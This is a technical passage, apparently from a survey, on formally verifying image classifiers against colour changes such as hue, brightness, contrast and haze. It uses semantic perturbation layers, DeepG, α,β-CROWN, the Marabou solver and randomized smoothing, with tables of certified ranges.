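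For unclipped brightness and contrast, the theorem loses no precision, because every blend is itself a brightness or contrast change within the range. But a blend of two hue shifts is not always a hue shift. Shifting the brown pixel $(0.6, 0.4, 0.2)$ by −60° and by +60° gives $(0.6, 0.2, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6, 0.2)$. Their average, $(0.5, 0.4, 0.3)$, is a duller brown with half the saturation, which no hue shift can produce.

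At ±90° the two versions are $(0.6, 0.2, 0.6)$ and $(0.2, 0.6, 0.2)$, which average to a grey of 0.4. Any two opposite hues average to grey in the same way, so averaging the −90° and +90° versions of a photograph turns every pixel grey at its own HSL lightness. A one-pass proof for ±90° would therefore also prove that the classifier gives the grey photograph the same label. If the classifier labels the grey photograph differently, no such proof exists, however good the lines are. Splitting the range at 0° gives two passes, neither of which includes opposite hues.

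When a one-pass proof fails, though, the cause is more likely to be the accumulated slack of the ReLU lines than blending. Without splitting, the average hue range for the convolutional CIFAR-10 network in the next table is about 24° either way, and blends hardly differ from real hue shifts within a range that narrow.

### What the Semantify-NN experiments certified

Mohapatra and colleagues tested 200 randomly chosen pictures on each network. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks were fully connected, with 2,048 neurons in most layers, and the third was a small convolutional network. All three classified 60–70% of unaltered pictures correctly. For GTSRB, they used a fully connected network with 256 neurons per layer and 94–95% accuracy, and a second version also trained on colour-altered pictures. They used existing verifiers, CROWN for the fully connected networks and CNN-Cert for the convolutional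 one.

They compared four ways of bounding the same colour change:

- The naive method takes the furthest that any pixel value can move and lets every value move that far independently.
- The weighted method gives each pixel value its own range but still treats the values as independent.
- The layer method puts the semantic perturbation layer in front of the network.
- The split method adds explicit splitting to the layer.

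A grid attack gives an upper limit by trying settings at regular intervals until one changes the label. Each table entry is an average over the pictures. One unit of hue is 60°.

| Change and network | Naive | Weighted | Layer | Layer, split | Grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hue** | | | | | |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.00316 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.00489 | 0.041 | 0.370 | 1.119 | 1.449 |
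| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.0067 | 0.046 | 0.395 | 1.794 | 1.964 |
| GTSRB | 0.01477 | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| GTSRB, colour-trained | 0.01512 | 0.092 | 0.785 | 2.407 | 2.474 |
| **Saturation** | | | | | |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.00167 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.00286 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.325 | 0.346 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.00348 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
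| GTSRB | 0.00951 | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| GTSRB, colour-trained | 0.00968 | 0.020 | 0.431 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| **Lightness** | | | | | |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.00043 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.00076 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.261 | 0.276 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.00096 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| GTSRB | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| GTSRB, colour-trained | 0.00268 | 0.005 | 0.148 | 0.362 | 0.398 |

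For hue on the convolutional network, the average range rises from 0.4° with the naive method to 2.8° with individual pixel ranges, 24° with the layer, and 108° when splitting is added. The attack found a failure at 118° on average. Across the table, the layer alone multiplies the naive range by 40 to 110, which is at or below the low end of the two to three orders of magnitude given in the paper's summary for the layer without splitting. Splitting multiplies the range again, by a factor of 1.06 for saturation on the colour-trained network up to 5.2 for lightness on the six-layer network.

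In 13 of the 15 rows, the range certified with splitting is at least 90% of the attack's figure, so the method usually certifies nearly all of the actual robustness of networks of this size. The exceptions are hue on the two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, at 67% and 77%. A finer grid could only lower the attack's figures, so the true gaps may be smaller.

These ranges are not full certificates, because each concerns the lead over a single wrong label picked at random. A full certificate needs a positive lead over all nine wrong labels in CIFAR-10, or all 42 in GTSRB, so its range is the smallest of the individual ranges. A random choice picks the label with the smallest range only one time in nine, or one in 42. For a photograph of a cat, for example, "cat" may still score higher than "truck" under colour changes much larger than the one at which "dog" overtakes "cat".

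The average ranges over which the label cannot change are therefore smaller than those reported, but the table doesn't show by how much. The comparison between proof and attack is still fair because the attack also used random targets. The averages also don't show how much the range varies between pictures. A mean of 108° could come from pictures that are nearly all safe to about 108°, or from some that are safe at every hue and others that fail after a very small shift. Certified accuracy at a fixed range would distinguish these cases, but the paper doesn't report it.

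### DeepG: fitting lines by sampling

Building a transformation from separate operations lets slack accumulate at every step, which matters most when the colour change comes after a rotation or scaling. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoid this with a system called DeepG. It treats the whole chain of changes as a single function of the parameters and finds a line below and a line above each output pixel. For the lower line, on one piece of the parameter range, it proceeds as follows:

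1. Draw settings at random and compute the pixel's value at each. Then solve a linear programme (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) for the line that stays below all the samples with the smallest average gap.
2. Bound how far this line could rise above the true curve between samples. Within an interval, the excess is at most its value at the centre plus half the interval's width times a bound on its slope. DeepG keeps dividing the interval with the highest bound until that bound is within a small tolerance of a value it has actually found.
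3. Lower the line by the bound plus the tolerance.

In one example, a digit is rotated by 0 to 45°, and five samples give the line $1.07 - 0.90\varphi$ for one pixel, where $\varphi$ is the angle in radians. The second step finds that this line exceeds the pixel's true value by at most 0.08 plus a tolerance of 0.02, so lowering it by 0.10 gives the final line, $0.97 - 0.90\varphi$. A separate verifier then propagates the lines for all pixels through the classifier.

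For brightness and contrast alone, this effort brings no benefit over a semantic perturbation layer, because each unclipped pixel value is already linear in the parameters. Balunović and colleagues therefore tested colour changes only in combination with geometric ones, and the colour changes were very small. They shifted brightness by 0.01 and 0.001, or about 2.5 and 0.25 levels on the 256-level scale, and changed contrast by 1% to 5%.

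Plain intervals, with the same pieces and roughly the same running time, certified at most 1% of pictures in these combined tests. Three years later, *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) made intervals work by changing both the verifier and the network. The verifier processes many narrow pieces on a graphics processor (GPU). Training penalises the network when the interval bounds fail on a small, randomly placed piece of the parameter range, so the trained network is easy to verify with intervals.

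| Combined change | DeepG: certified | Seconds per image | Yang and colleagues: certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 34.0% | 155 | 92.6% | 0.005 |
| MNIST: shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 72.0% | 72 | 96.3% | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10: scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 43.0% | 163 | 42.3% | 2.7 |

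The two systems certified differently trained networks, and the DeepG figures cover only 100 test pictures, while Yang and colleagues' figures cover 10,000. On the same 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, Yang and colleagues certified 49%. Much of their gain comes from the training. For networks without that training, *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) reports significantly better certified accuracy with Super-DeepG, a successor to DeepG, than with the interval verifier.

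Splitting the parameter ranges into narrow pieces is less practical for a bias field, a smooth pattern of brightening and darkening that multiplies pixel values by different factors in different parts of the image. One benchmark uses 16 parameters, so halving each range would create 65,536 pieces. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, found that interval bounds were often very loose for such changes. Training with symbolic bounds, which keep the link to the parameters, raised certified robustness by up to 31%.

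### Larger verifiers, small colour tests

Verifiers have improved a great deal since the Semantify-NN experiments. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, descends from the CROWN verifier that Mohapatra and colleagues used. It won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), and won again in 2026. It searches for the best slopes $\alpha$ by gradient ascent, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. If the bound is still not positive, it splits the problem into pieces and tries again. It can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once on a GPU, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). The 2025 version added a step that discards parts of a piece that need no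 further checking. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that this step cut the running time by more than half on one control problem.

The networks have grown too. The 2026 competition included CIFAR-100 classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and VGG16, an ImageNet-sized network with 138 million. But size alone is a poor guide to the range a verifier can certify. The competition's two vision transformers had under 80,000 parameters, and the task was to verify them against pixel noise of 1/255, or one intensity level.

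None of the 30 scored benchmarks in 2026 is named for brightness, contrast, hue or saturation. The closest precedent is the bias-field benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). Like Semantify-NN, it added layers in front of the classifier, a CIFAR-10 network with eight convolutional layers. Each picture had its own extended network, with 363,000 parameters and 45,000 neurons.

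Work on bias fields has also covered the largest networks. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a verifier that handles networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs, trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and medical scans. A bias field that is uniform across the image is a contrast factor, so this is good evidence that the approach can run on large networks under contrast changes. It is weaker evidence for hue and saturation changes, which mix the colour channels and change slope more often.

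Tests of plain colour changes have stayed small. In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam used α,β-CROWN to verify clipped brightness shifts of 5 and 10 levels on 28×28-pixel medical images. Their fully connected network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 71 cases that another verifier, Marabou, left undecided across the brightness and pixel-noise tests, mostly by finding a setting that changed the label.

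They also conclude that brightness shifts expose worse failures than pixel noise, but they compared those shifts with noise of only 1 to 5 levels. The set of all pixel changes of up to 5 levels includes every brightness shift of up to 5 levels, so a shift cannot be harder to withstand than the full set of pixel changes of the same maximum size.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (August 2026) still used MNIST networks for contrast changes of 10% and brightness changes of 1%, combined with rotations of 2°. Splitting each of the three ranges into 4 to 10 parts produced 64 to 1,000 problems per picture. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) verified the behaviour of driving controllers under brightness changes through an input about 600 times smaller than the picture. Brückner and Lomuscio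 ran a prepended layer on standard competition networks, but for blurring and sharpening.

No published work appears to have repeated the hue, saturation and lightness experiments on larger networks with a current verifier. The parts for such a test exist, since the layer needs a single input, α,β-CROWN accepts general network structures, and the CIFAR-100 classifiers from the competition are publicly available. If a single hue angle were split into thousands of pieces, α,β-CROWN could easily process them all at once, at least on small networks. It is unknown how narrow the pieces must be for the bounds on a network with millions of parameters to become positive.

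## Finding the largest safe range with an exact solver

When bound propagation fails to certify a range, the range may contain a setting that changes the label, or the bounds may just be too loose. Given enough time, an exact solver either proves that the label stays the same across the range or finds a setting that changes it. Running it on wider and narrower ranges gives the largest safe range for each picture. Elboher and colleagues did this for the prototype Airbus runway classifier, using a solver called Marabou.

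### What the solver decides

Marabou takes a network, limits on its inputs and a condition that describes an error, such as "some other label scores at least as high as the correct one". It then searches for an input within the limits that meets the condition. Any such input is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists is a deterministic certificate.

ReLUs make this search hard, but each one is linear once it is known to be on (positive input) or off (negative input), so a solver can work through the combinations of on and off. For example, the two-pixel network from the previous section has a lead of $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.05+b) + 0.1$ for $b$ between −0.2 and 0.2.

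| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Values of $b$ | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | −0.05 to 0.2 | 0.15 |
| on | off | −0.1 to −0.05 | $0.2 + b$, so at least 0.1 |
| off | off | −0.2 to −0.1 | 0.1 |
| off | on | none | – |

The smallest lead is 0.1, which is the true minimum. Straight-line bounds over the whole range gave only 0.0375.

A network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ on/off combinations. Marabou uses bounds to show that many ReLUs are always on or always off within the range, which rules out most combinations without checking them. But the problem is NP-hard, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Users therefore set a time limit, and a query that reaches it ends as "unknown".

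Colour changes are usually easier for an exact solver to verify than pixel noise. Without clipping, the input to each first-layer ReLU is a linear function of $b$, so the ReLU switches at most once as $b$ crosses its range. A thousand first-layer ReLUs therefore have at most 1,001 on/off combinations, but can have vastly more if every pixel varies independently. ReLUs in later layers can switch more often, even with one parameter.

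Even when a solver's method is exact, its software can have bugs. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) reports that a popular verifier declared some unsafe cases safe because of a bug, since fixed, in how it handled "or" conditions on the outputs. One version of Marabou also produces a proof of its answer, and Elboher and colleagues plan to use it in later work.

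### Encoding brightness and contrast

The pictures come from taxiing videos that Airbus collected on 400 flights. Each is a crop around one object, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The classifier has about 8,000 ReLUs, and Airbus does not intend to use it in a product. It labels 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures (85.3%) correctly, and Elboher and colleagues ran the solver on those 1,145.

For brightness, they put a new input layer in front of the network, with one neuron for each pixel $x'_i$ and one extra neuron for the shift $b$. All the weights are 1, so the original network receives

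$$x_i = x'_i + b, \qquad -\beta \le b \le \beta.$$

Fixing each $x'_i$ at its value in the picture limits the query to brightness changes. Letting each one vary by up to $\epsilon$ around that value adds pixel noise. The same extended network works for every picture, because the pixel values are set through the bounds on its inputs.

The formula for contrast is $x_i = (x'_i - \mu)\,c + \mu$, with $c$ between $1-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$ and $\mu$ fixed at 0.2585. It multiplies the pixel value by $c$, and solvers of this kind generally accept only linear operations, so either the pixel value or $c$ must be constant. Elboher and colleagues hold the image constant, which leaves $c$ as the only input, with weights $x'_i - \mu$. Each image therefore needs its own network, as with a semantic perturbation layer.

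They saw no immediate way to combine noise with contrast. Adding noise after the contrast change would avoid multiplying the two, but would again require 1,024 inputs. Combining brightness with contrast is simpler, since $(x'_i - \mu)\,c + \mu + b$ is linear in $c$ and $b$ and needs only one more input neuron. They leave that combination to future work. Neither of their formulas includes clipping, so a brightness range of 0.5 can include pixel values from −0.5 to 1.5.

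### Widening and narrowing the range

If a picture is safe for shifts of up to 0.3, it is also safe for shifts of up to 0.2, because the wider range contains the narrower one. As the range widens, the verdict can therefore change only once, from safe to unsafe.

For contrast, Elboher and colleagues used binary search over nine values of $\gamma$, from 0.1 to 0.9. They tried every picture at 0.5 first. The 839 pictures that passed went on to 0.7, and the 306 that failed went back to 0.2. Each picture needed at most about four solver calls. The search made 3,915 calls in total, 62% fewer than the 10,305 needed to check every value.

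Brightness and noise together form a grid, with six values of $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5 and five values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.2. The search follows the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations:

1. Start with no brightness shift and the highest noise level.
2. If the solver finds a counterexample, mark all larger shifts at that noise level as unsafe and go down one noise level.
3. If it proves safety, mark all lower noise levels at that shift as safe and go up to the next larger shift.
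4. If it gives no answer, record "unknown", run a binary search over the lower noise levels at the same shift, and then go up to the next shift.

If the solver answers every query, the search takes at most 10 calls for the 30 combinations. In practice the solver ran 13,231 times, about 12 times per picture, and the other 59% of the results followed from its answers.

### How the runway classifier did

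The time limit was 22,500 seconds (6.25 hours) per query and 80 hours per picture. In the brightness and noise tests, 48 pictures exceeded the 80-hour limit, which left 1,097. The contrast figures cover all 1,145.

| Change | Size | Proved safe | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, $\beta$ | 0.1 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0 |
| | 0.3 | 92.3% | 7.7% | 0 |
| | 0.5 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 0 |
| Contrast, $\gamma$ | 0.1 | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0 |
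| | 0.3 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0 |
| | 0.5 | 73.3% | 26.7% | 0 |
| | 0.7 | 42.8% | 57.1% | 0.1% |
| | 0.9 | 21.0% | 78.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel noise, $\epsilon$ | 0.05 | 21.4% | 29.6% | 49.0% |
| | 0.1 | 1.3% | 75.6% | 23.2% |
| | 0.2 | 0.2% | 99.1% | 0.7% |

These figures are shares of the correctly labelled pictures. Over all 1,342 test pictures, certified accuracy is 71% for brightness shifts of up to 0.5 and 63% for contrast changes of up to 0.5. In the brightness figure, the 48 unfinished pictures count as failures.

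Noise was bound to do at least as much damage as a brightness shift of the same size, but the gap is large. 98% of pictures are safe against brightness shifts of up to 0.1, compared with about 1% against noise of up to 0.1. Robustness looks somewhat worse for contrast than for brightness, although Elboher and colleagues describe the two as similar. A contrast change of 0.5 moves a pixel by at most 0.37, less than a brightness shift of 0.5, yet it changes the label of twice as many pictures.

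Brightness proofs took 70 to 84 seconds on average, and contrast proofs between 19 seconds and 5 minutes. Noise proofs at $\epsilon = 0.15$ averaged 39 minutes, even without the queries that never finished. The few unanswered contrast queries stopped after about a minute, far short of the limit, so something other than time must have ended them. (The text says that no contrast query timed out.)

### Haze, and why single settings are not enough

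The binary search is reliable because every query covers a whole range. Testing one setting at a time can go wrong, as Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, found with haze. They model haze of density $\epsilon$ and colour $C$ as

$$x' = (1-\epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\, C,$$

which for grey haze is the same as lowering the contrast about $C$. The formula is linear in $\epsilon$, so Marabou can handle it directly. They halved the interval between a safe and an unsafe density until it was narrower than 0.002, once by testing single densities and once by proving that every density up to a limit was safe.

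The two methods agreed on all 30 traffic-sign pictures. On CIFAR-10 they disagreed about one picture of a truck, which the network labelled as a car at a density of 0.0723, correctly again at 0.18, and as a bird at 0.365. Testing put the limit at 0.365, five times too high. This can happen because a search that starts at 0.5 and finds the picture correctly labelled at 0.25 never tests values below 0.25. Such disagreements were rare, but the networks were small, and the CIFAR-10 ones classified fewer than half of the test pictures correctly.

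Robustness to pixel noise was also a poor guide to robustness to haze. For one traffic sign, two networks failed at the same noise level, 0.002, but one tolerated haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225.

Paterson and colleagues tested contrast but didn't verify it. They transformed each pixel to $(x - 0.5\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$ and clipped the result. This expression isn't linear in $\epsilon$, but it can be rewritten as $0.5 + f(x - 0.5)$ with $f = 1/(1-\epsilon)$, which is linear in $f$. Clipping can be encoded with two ReLUs per pixel, so Marabou could in principle have verified contrast as well.

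### Landing, uneven lighting and weather

The number of parameters describing the image change can matter more than the size of the network. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, verified a Boeing network that locates 16 points on a runway during landing. It has about 1.6 million nonlinear units, roughly 200 times as many as the Airbus classifier. Their solver splits on ReLUs and passes whatever remains to a general-purpose optimiser. With a three-hour limit, it resolved every brightness and contrast query on 20 pictures but left 12 of the 20 noise queries unresolved at a noise level of 0.001.

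The network was safe on 16 of the 20 pictures for brightness shifts up to 0.05, and on 18 for contrast changes up to 0.05. Two pictures failed within a shift of 0.0005, about an eighth of one intensity level. The criterion is strict, since a picture fails if any of the 16 points moves by a single pixel. *VerifIoU* (2024) instead measures the overlap between the predicted and true runway boxes, where 1 is a perfect match. Under a brightness change of 0.002, the guaranteed overlap fell to 0.34 in the worst frame of a landing approach. This is a lower limit from bound propagation, so the real overlap may be higher.

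Henriksen and Lomuscio tested a brain-scan classifier with 311,000 ReLUs against lighting that varies across a picture. They modelled the lighting as bias fields given by cubic polynomials in the pixels' position, as defined in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, and included clipping. At the strongest setting, they could certify none of the test scans for a normally trained network, but 96.6% after training with symbolic bounds, and accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 97.4%. They certified with bounds alone, so the failure to certify any scans for the normally trained network may be partly due to loose bounds, and an exact solver might have proved some of those scans safe.

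For driving, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, replaced the formula with pairs of simulated pictures. The CARLA driving simulator rendered the same view in clear weather and in fog, at night or in low sun, and a single parameter $s$ blended the two:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{cond}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

They used bound propagation with input splitting to bound how far the steering command could drift, on networks with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs. One network had its worst steering error at an intermediate strength, so it would have passed a check of only the two rendered pictures. On one road, a single calculation covered 133 camera positions and took minutes on one GPU.

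They had first tried a standard formula for fog. It matched the simulator's fog fairly well, explaining 85% of the variation in the road area, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. A proof about a formula can therefore be misleading about how the network handles real weather, even when the altered images look right. Blending has a similar but smaller weakness, because a half-strength blend may not match what the simulator would render for half as much fog.

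### What a timeout means

When a query times out, the image may be safe or may have a counterexample that the solver did not reach, and which is more likely depends on the study. In the medical-image tests by DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam, Marabou had 120 seconds per query and left 71 queries unanswered. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 62 of them. Only 49 of the 249 queries that Marabou answered had counterexamples, so a timeout in that study strongly suggested that a counterexample existed.

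In the runway study, by contrast, the solver took an average of 51 seconds to find a counterexample and 315 seconds to prove a picture safe at a noise level of 0.05. If that pattern continues beyond the time limit, many of the pictures it left undecided are safe.

Certified accuracy has to count every timeout as a failure, so it is a lower limit on the share of safe pictures. Counting every timeout as safe gives an upper limit. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) reports both figures. For the runway classifier at a noise level of 0.05, the share of safe pictures is between 21% and 70%. For brightness alone, the two limits are equal on the 1,097 pictures the solver finished. Including the other 48 puts the share at a shift of 0.5 between 84% and 88%.

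A timeout at one range doesn't invalidate the results at others. If the solver proves that a range of 0.3 is safe, times out at 0.4 and refutes 0.5, the largest safe range lies between 0.3 and 0.5. With only one colour parameter, the user can try a few thousand settings between 0.3 and 0.4, which takes seconds and will often expose a failure. If none turns up, the user can split that interval into pieces that are easier for the solver to check, leaving only the pieces that still time out unresolved within it.

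## Randomized smoothing over a brightness shift

For brightness shifts, randomized smoothing replaces the network's single answer with a vote over randomly brightened and darkened copies of the picture. A label's share of the vote can change only gradually as the picture gets brighter, so the vote share on one picture gives a probabilistic certificate for a range of shifts.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the first tight guarantee of this kind, for noise added separately to every pixel. Two later papers, *TSS* (Li and colleagues) and *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020), appeared at about the same time and added the noise to the parameter of a transformation instead. Both give the same formula for a brightness shift.

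### The smoothed classifier

The ordinary network $h$ is the base classifier. Take a random number $\varepsilon$ from a smoothing distribution, here a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and add it to every value in the picture. The probability that the base classifier then answers $y$ is

$$q(y \mid x) = P\big(h(x + \varepsilon) = y\big).$$

The smoothed classifier $g(x)$ returns the label with the highest $q$. With $\sigma = 0.4$, about 68% of the random shifts lie between −0.4 and 0.4, and about 95% between −0.8 and 0.8.

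In the slides *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, Li, Weber and colleagues give the example of a picture that the base classifier labels "panda" for 80% of the shifts, "monkey" for 15% and "cat" for 5%, so the smoothed classifier returns "panda". Suppose the base classifier gets the picture wrong at every shift between 0.200 and 0.201. An attacker who finds this interval can fool the base classifier every time. But with $\sigma = 0.4$, fewer than one random shift in a thousand falls in the interval, so these errors hardly affect the vote.

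### Resolvable transformations

Suppose an attacker brightens the picture by $b$ before the smoothed classifier receives it. The smoothed classifier adds its own random shift on top:

$$(x + b) + \varepsilon = x + (b + \varepsilon).$$

The vote on the brightened picture is therefore the same as a vote on the original picture with random shifts centred on $b$ instead of 0, and the whole proof depends on this equivalence.

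Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter. In symbols, for every $\alpha$ there is a function $\gamma_\alpha$ with

$$\phi(\phi(x, \alpha), \beta) = \phi(x, \gamma_\alpha(\beta)).$$

They also require $\gamma_\alpha$ to be smooth and one-to-one, so that the new parameter still has a well-defined probability density. Brightness is the simplest case, with $\gamma_\alpha(\beta) = \alpha + \beta$. They call this case additive, and Fischer and colleagues call it "composable".

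Rotation is not resolvable, because turning a picture by 15° twice gives slightly different pixel values from turning it by 30° once. Software has to estimate values between pixels at each turn, which causes the difference. A brightness shift also stops being resolvable if software clips the values after the first shift, so the proof assumes no clipping.

### The worst classifier that fits the votes

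Let $c$ be the winning label on the original picture and $p_A$ its share of the vote. The only information the proof uses about the base classifier is $p_A$. It then bounds how badly any base classifier with that vote share could do on the brightened picture.

Brightness shifts, measured from the original picture, follow a bell curve centred at 0 when smoothing the original picture and at $b$ when smoothing the brightened one. Let $A$ be the set of shifts for which the base classifier returns $c$, and let $p_A$ be its probability under the first curve. If every set with probability $p_A$ under the first curve has probability greater than one half under the second, the smoothed classifier also returns $c$ on the brightened picture.

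The height of the second curve divided by the height of the first, at a shift $s$, is

$$\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} = \exp\left(\frac{b\,s}{\sigma^2} - \frac{b^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

For a positive $b$, this ratio rises with $s$, so dark shifts have more weight in the vote on the original picture than in the vote on the brightened one. The worst possible base classifier therefore answers $c$ at every shift up to some threshold $t$ and gives a single wrong label at every shift above it.

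Among sets of shifts with the same probability under the first curve, the set below $t$ has the lowest probability under the second. Any other such set replaces some shifts below $t$ with shifts above $t$ that are equally probable under the first curve. The ratio is higher above $t$, so this replacement can only increase the probability under the second curve. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing, which Li and colleagues prove in a general form that also covers other smoothing distributions.

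The rest is arithmetic. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The threshold has to satisfy $\Phi(t/\sigma) = p_A$, so $t = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. On the brightened picture, the worst classifier still gives $c$ a vote share of

$$\Phi\left(\frac{t - b}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{b}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is more than one half as long as $b$ is below $t$. Darkening is the mirror image, so the certificate covers every shift smaller in size than

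$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $\sigma = 0.4$ and a vote share of 90%, $R$ is 0.51. If the attacker brightens the picture by 0.3, at least 70% of the votes still go to $c$.

Cohen and colleagues showed for pixel noise that a larger radius can't be justified from the vote share alone, and the same holds here. The threshold classifier has exactly the observed vote share, and its smoothed version changes its answer just beyond $t$. The certificate is therefore exact in the brighter direction for a picture that the base classifier gets wrong only when it becomes too bright. For other pictures, the certificate underestimates the range of safe shifts. If the 10% of wrong votes are split evenly between very dark and very bright copies, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer for shifts up to about 0.66, but the certificate only covers shifts up to 0.51.

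A second number can help. If $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's vote share, the radius becomes

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

For the panda, with $\sigma = 0.4$, this gives 0.38. If $p_B$ is unknown, we have to assume that all the other votes went to a single rival label, so $p_B = 1 - p_A$. The formula then reduces to the earlier one and gives 0.34. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the version using both $p_A$ and $p_B$ can certify a picture even when the winning label has less than half the vote. The usual procedure still sets $p_B = 1 - p_A$ because it then has to estimate only one probability.

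### The procedure, step by step

1. Train the base classifier on randomly brightened and darkened pictures.
2. For the picture to certify, draw a small sample of random shifts and note the most frequent label, $c$.
3. Draw 100,000 new shifts and count how many of the shifted copies get the label $c$.
4. Turn that count into a lower bound on $p_A$ that is wrong with a probability of at most 0.001.
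5. If the lower bound is not above one half, abstain. Otherwise put it into the formula for $R$. The picture has a certificate for shifts of up to 0.4 if $R$ is larger than 0.4.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but one that was not trained on shifted pictures usually gives a small $R$. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that, under pixel noise, the answers of a network trained only on clean pictures fluctuate so much that certified accuracy falls sharply. Li and colleagues therefore train on shifts drawn from the smoothing distribution. They also add consistency regularisation, which penalises the network for giving different answers to differently shifted copies of one picture. For ImageNet, they started from a publicly available ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and trained it for only two more passes through the training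 set.

Steps 2 and 3 need separate samples. The label with the most votes in a sample may lead partly by luck, and counting the same votes again could make the bound too high. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which certifies a system for matching images, describes both draws and gives the bound for step 4, called the Clopper–Pearson bound. If $K$ of $N$ votes go to $c$, the bound is the value of $p$ at which the probability of $K$ or more votes is 0.001. Statistics libraries compute it as the 0.001 quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $K$ and $N - K + 1$. When all the votes agree, the condition reduces to $p^N = 0.001$.

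### ImageNet with a standard deviation of 0.4

For ImageNet, Li and colleagues set $\sigma = 0.4$ and certify shifts of up to 0.4. The radius must then be at least one standard deviation, which requires $\Phi^{-1}(p_A) \geq 1$, or $p_A \geq 0.841$. The observed share has to be slightly higher to allow for sampling error.

| Shifts drawn | Share of votes needed to certify 0.4 | $R$ if all votes agree |
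|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.0% | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 87.7% | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 85.3% | 1.28 |
| 100,000 | 84.5% | 1.52 |

With 100,000 unanimous votes, the lower bound on $p_A$ is 0.99993 and $R$ is about 1.52, which is more than the whole pixel scale. Adding 1.52 to a picture pushes even its black pixels past white, so no ordinary image file could store the result. The network in the experiment can still classify such a picture because a shift without clipping destroys no detail. A network that first subtracted the picture's average value from every pixel would give the same answer for every $b$, even without smoothing. Unclipped brightness is therefore an unusually easy change to withstand, and good results on it are weak evidence of robustness to harder changes.

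A larger $\sigma$ lowers the vote share needed to certify a given range, but the base classifier then has to recognise much darker and brighter copies. Certifying a range of 0.4 requires a vote share of 97.7% with $\sigma = 0.2$, but only 69% with $\sigma = 0.8$. Accuracy is not very sensitive to this choice. When Li and colleagues raised $\sigma$ from 0.3 to 0.5 on ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 73.2% to 69.4%, and certified accuracy for the 0.4 range fell by slightly less.

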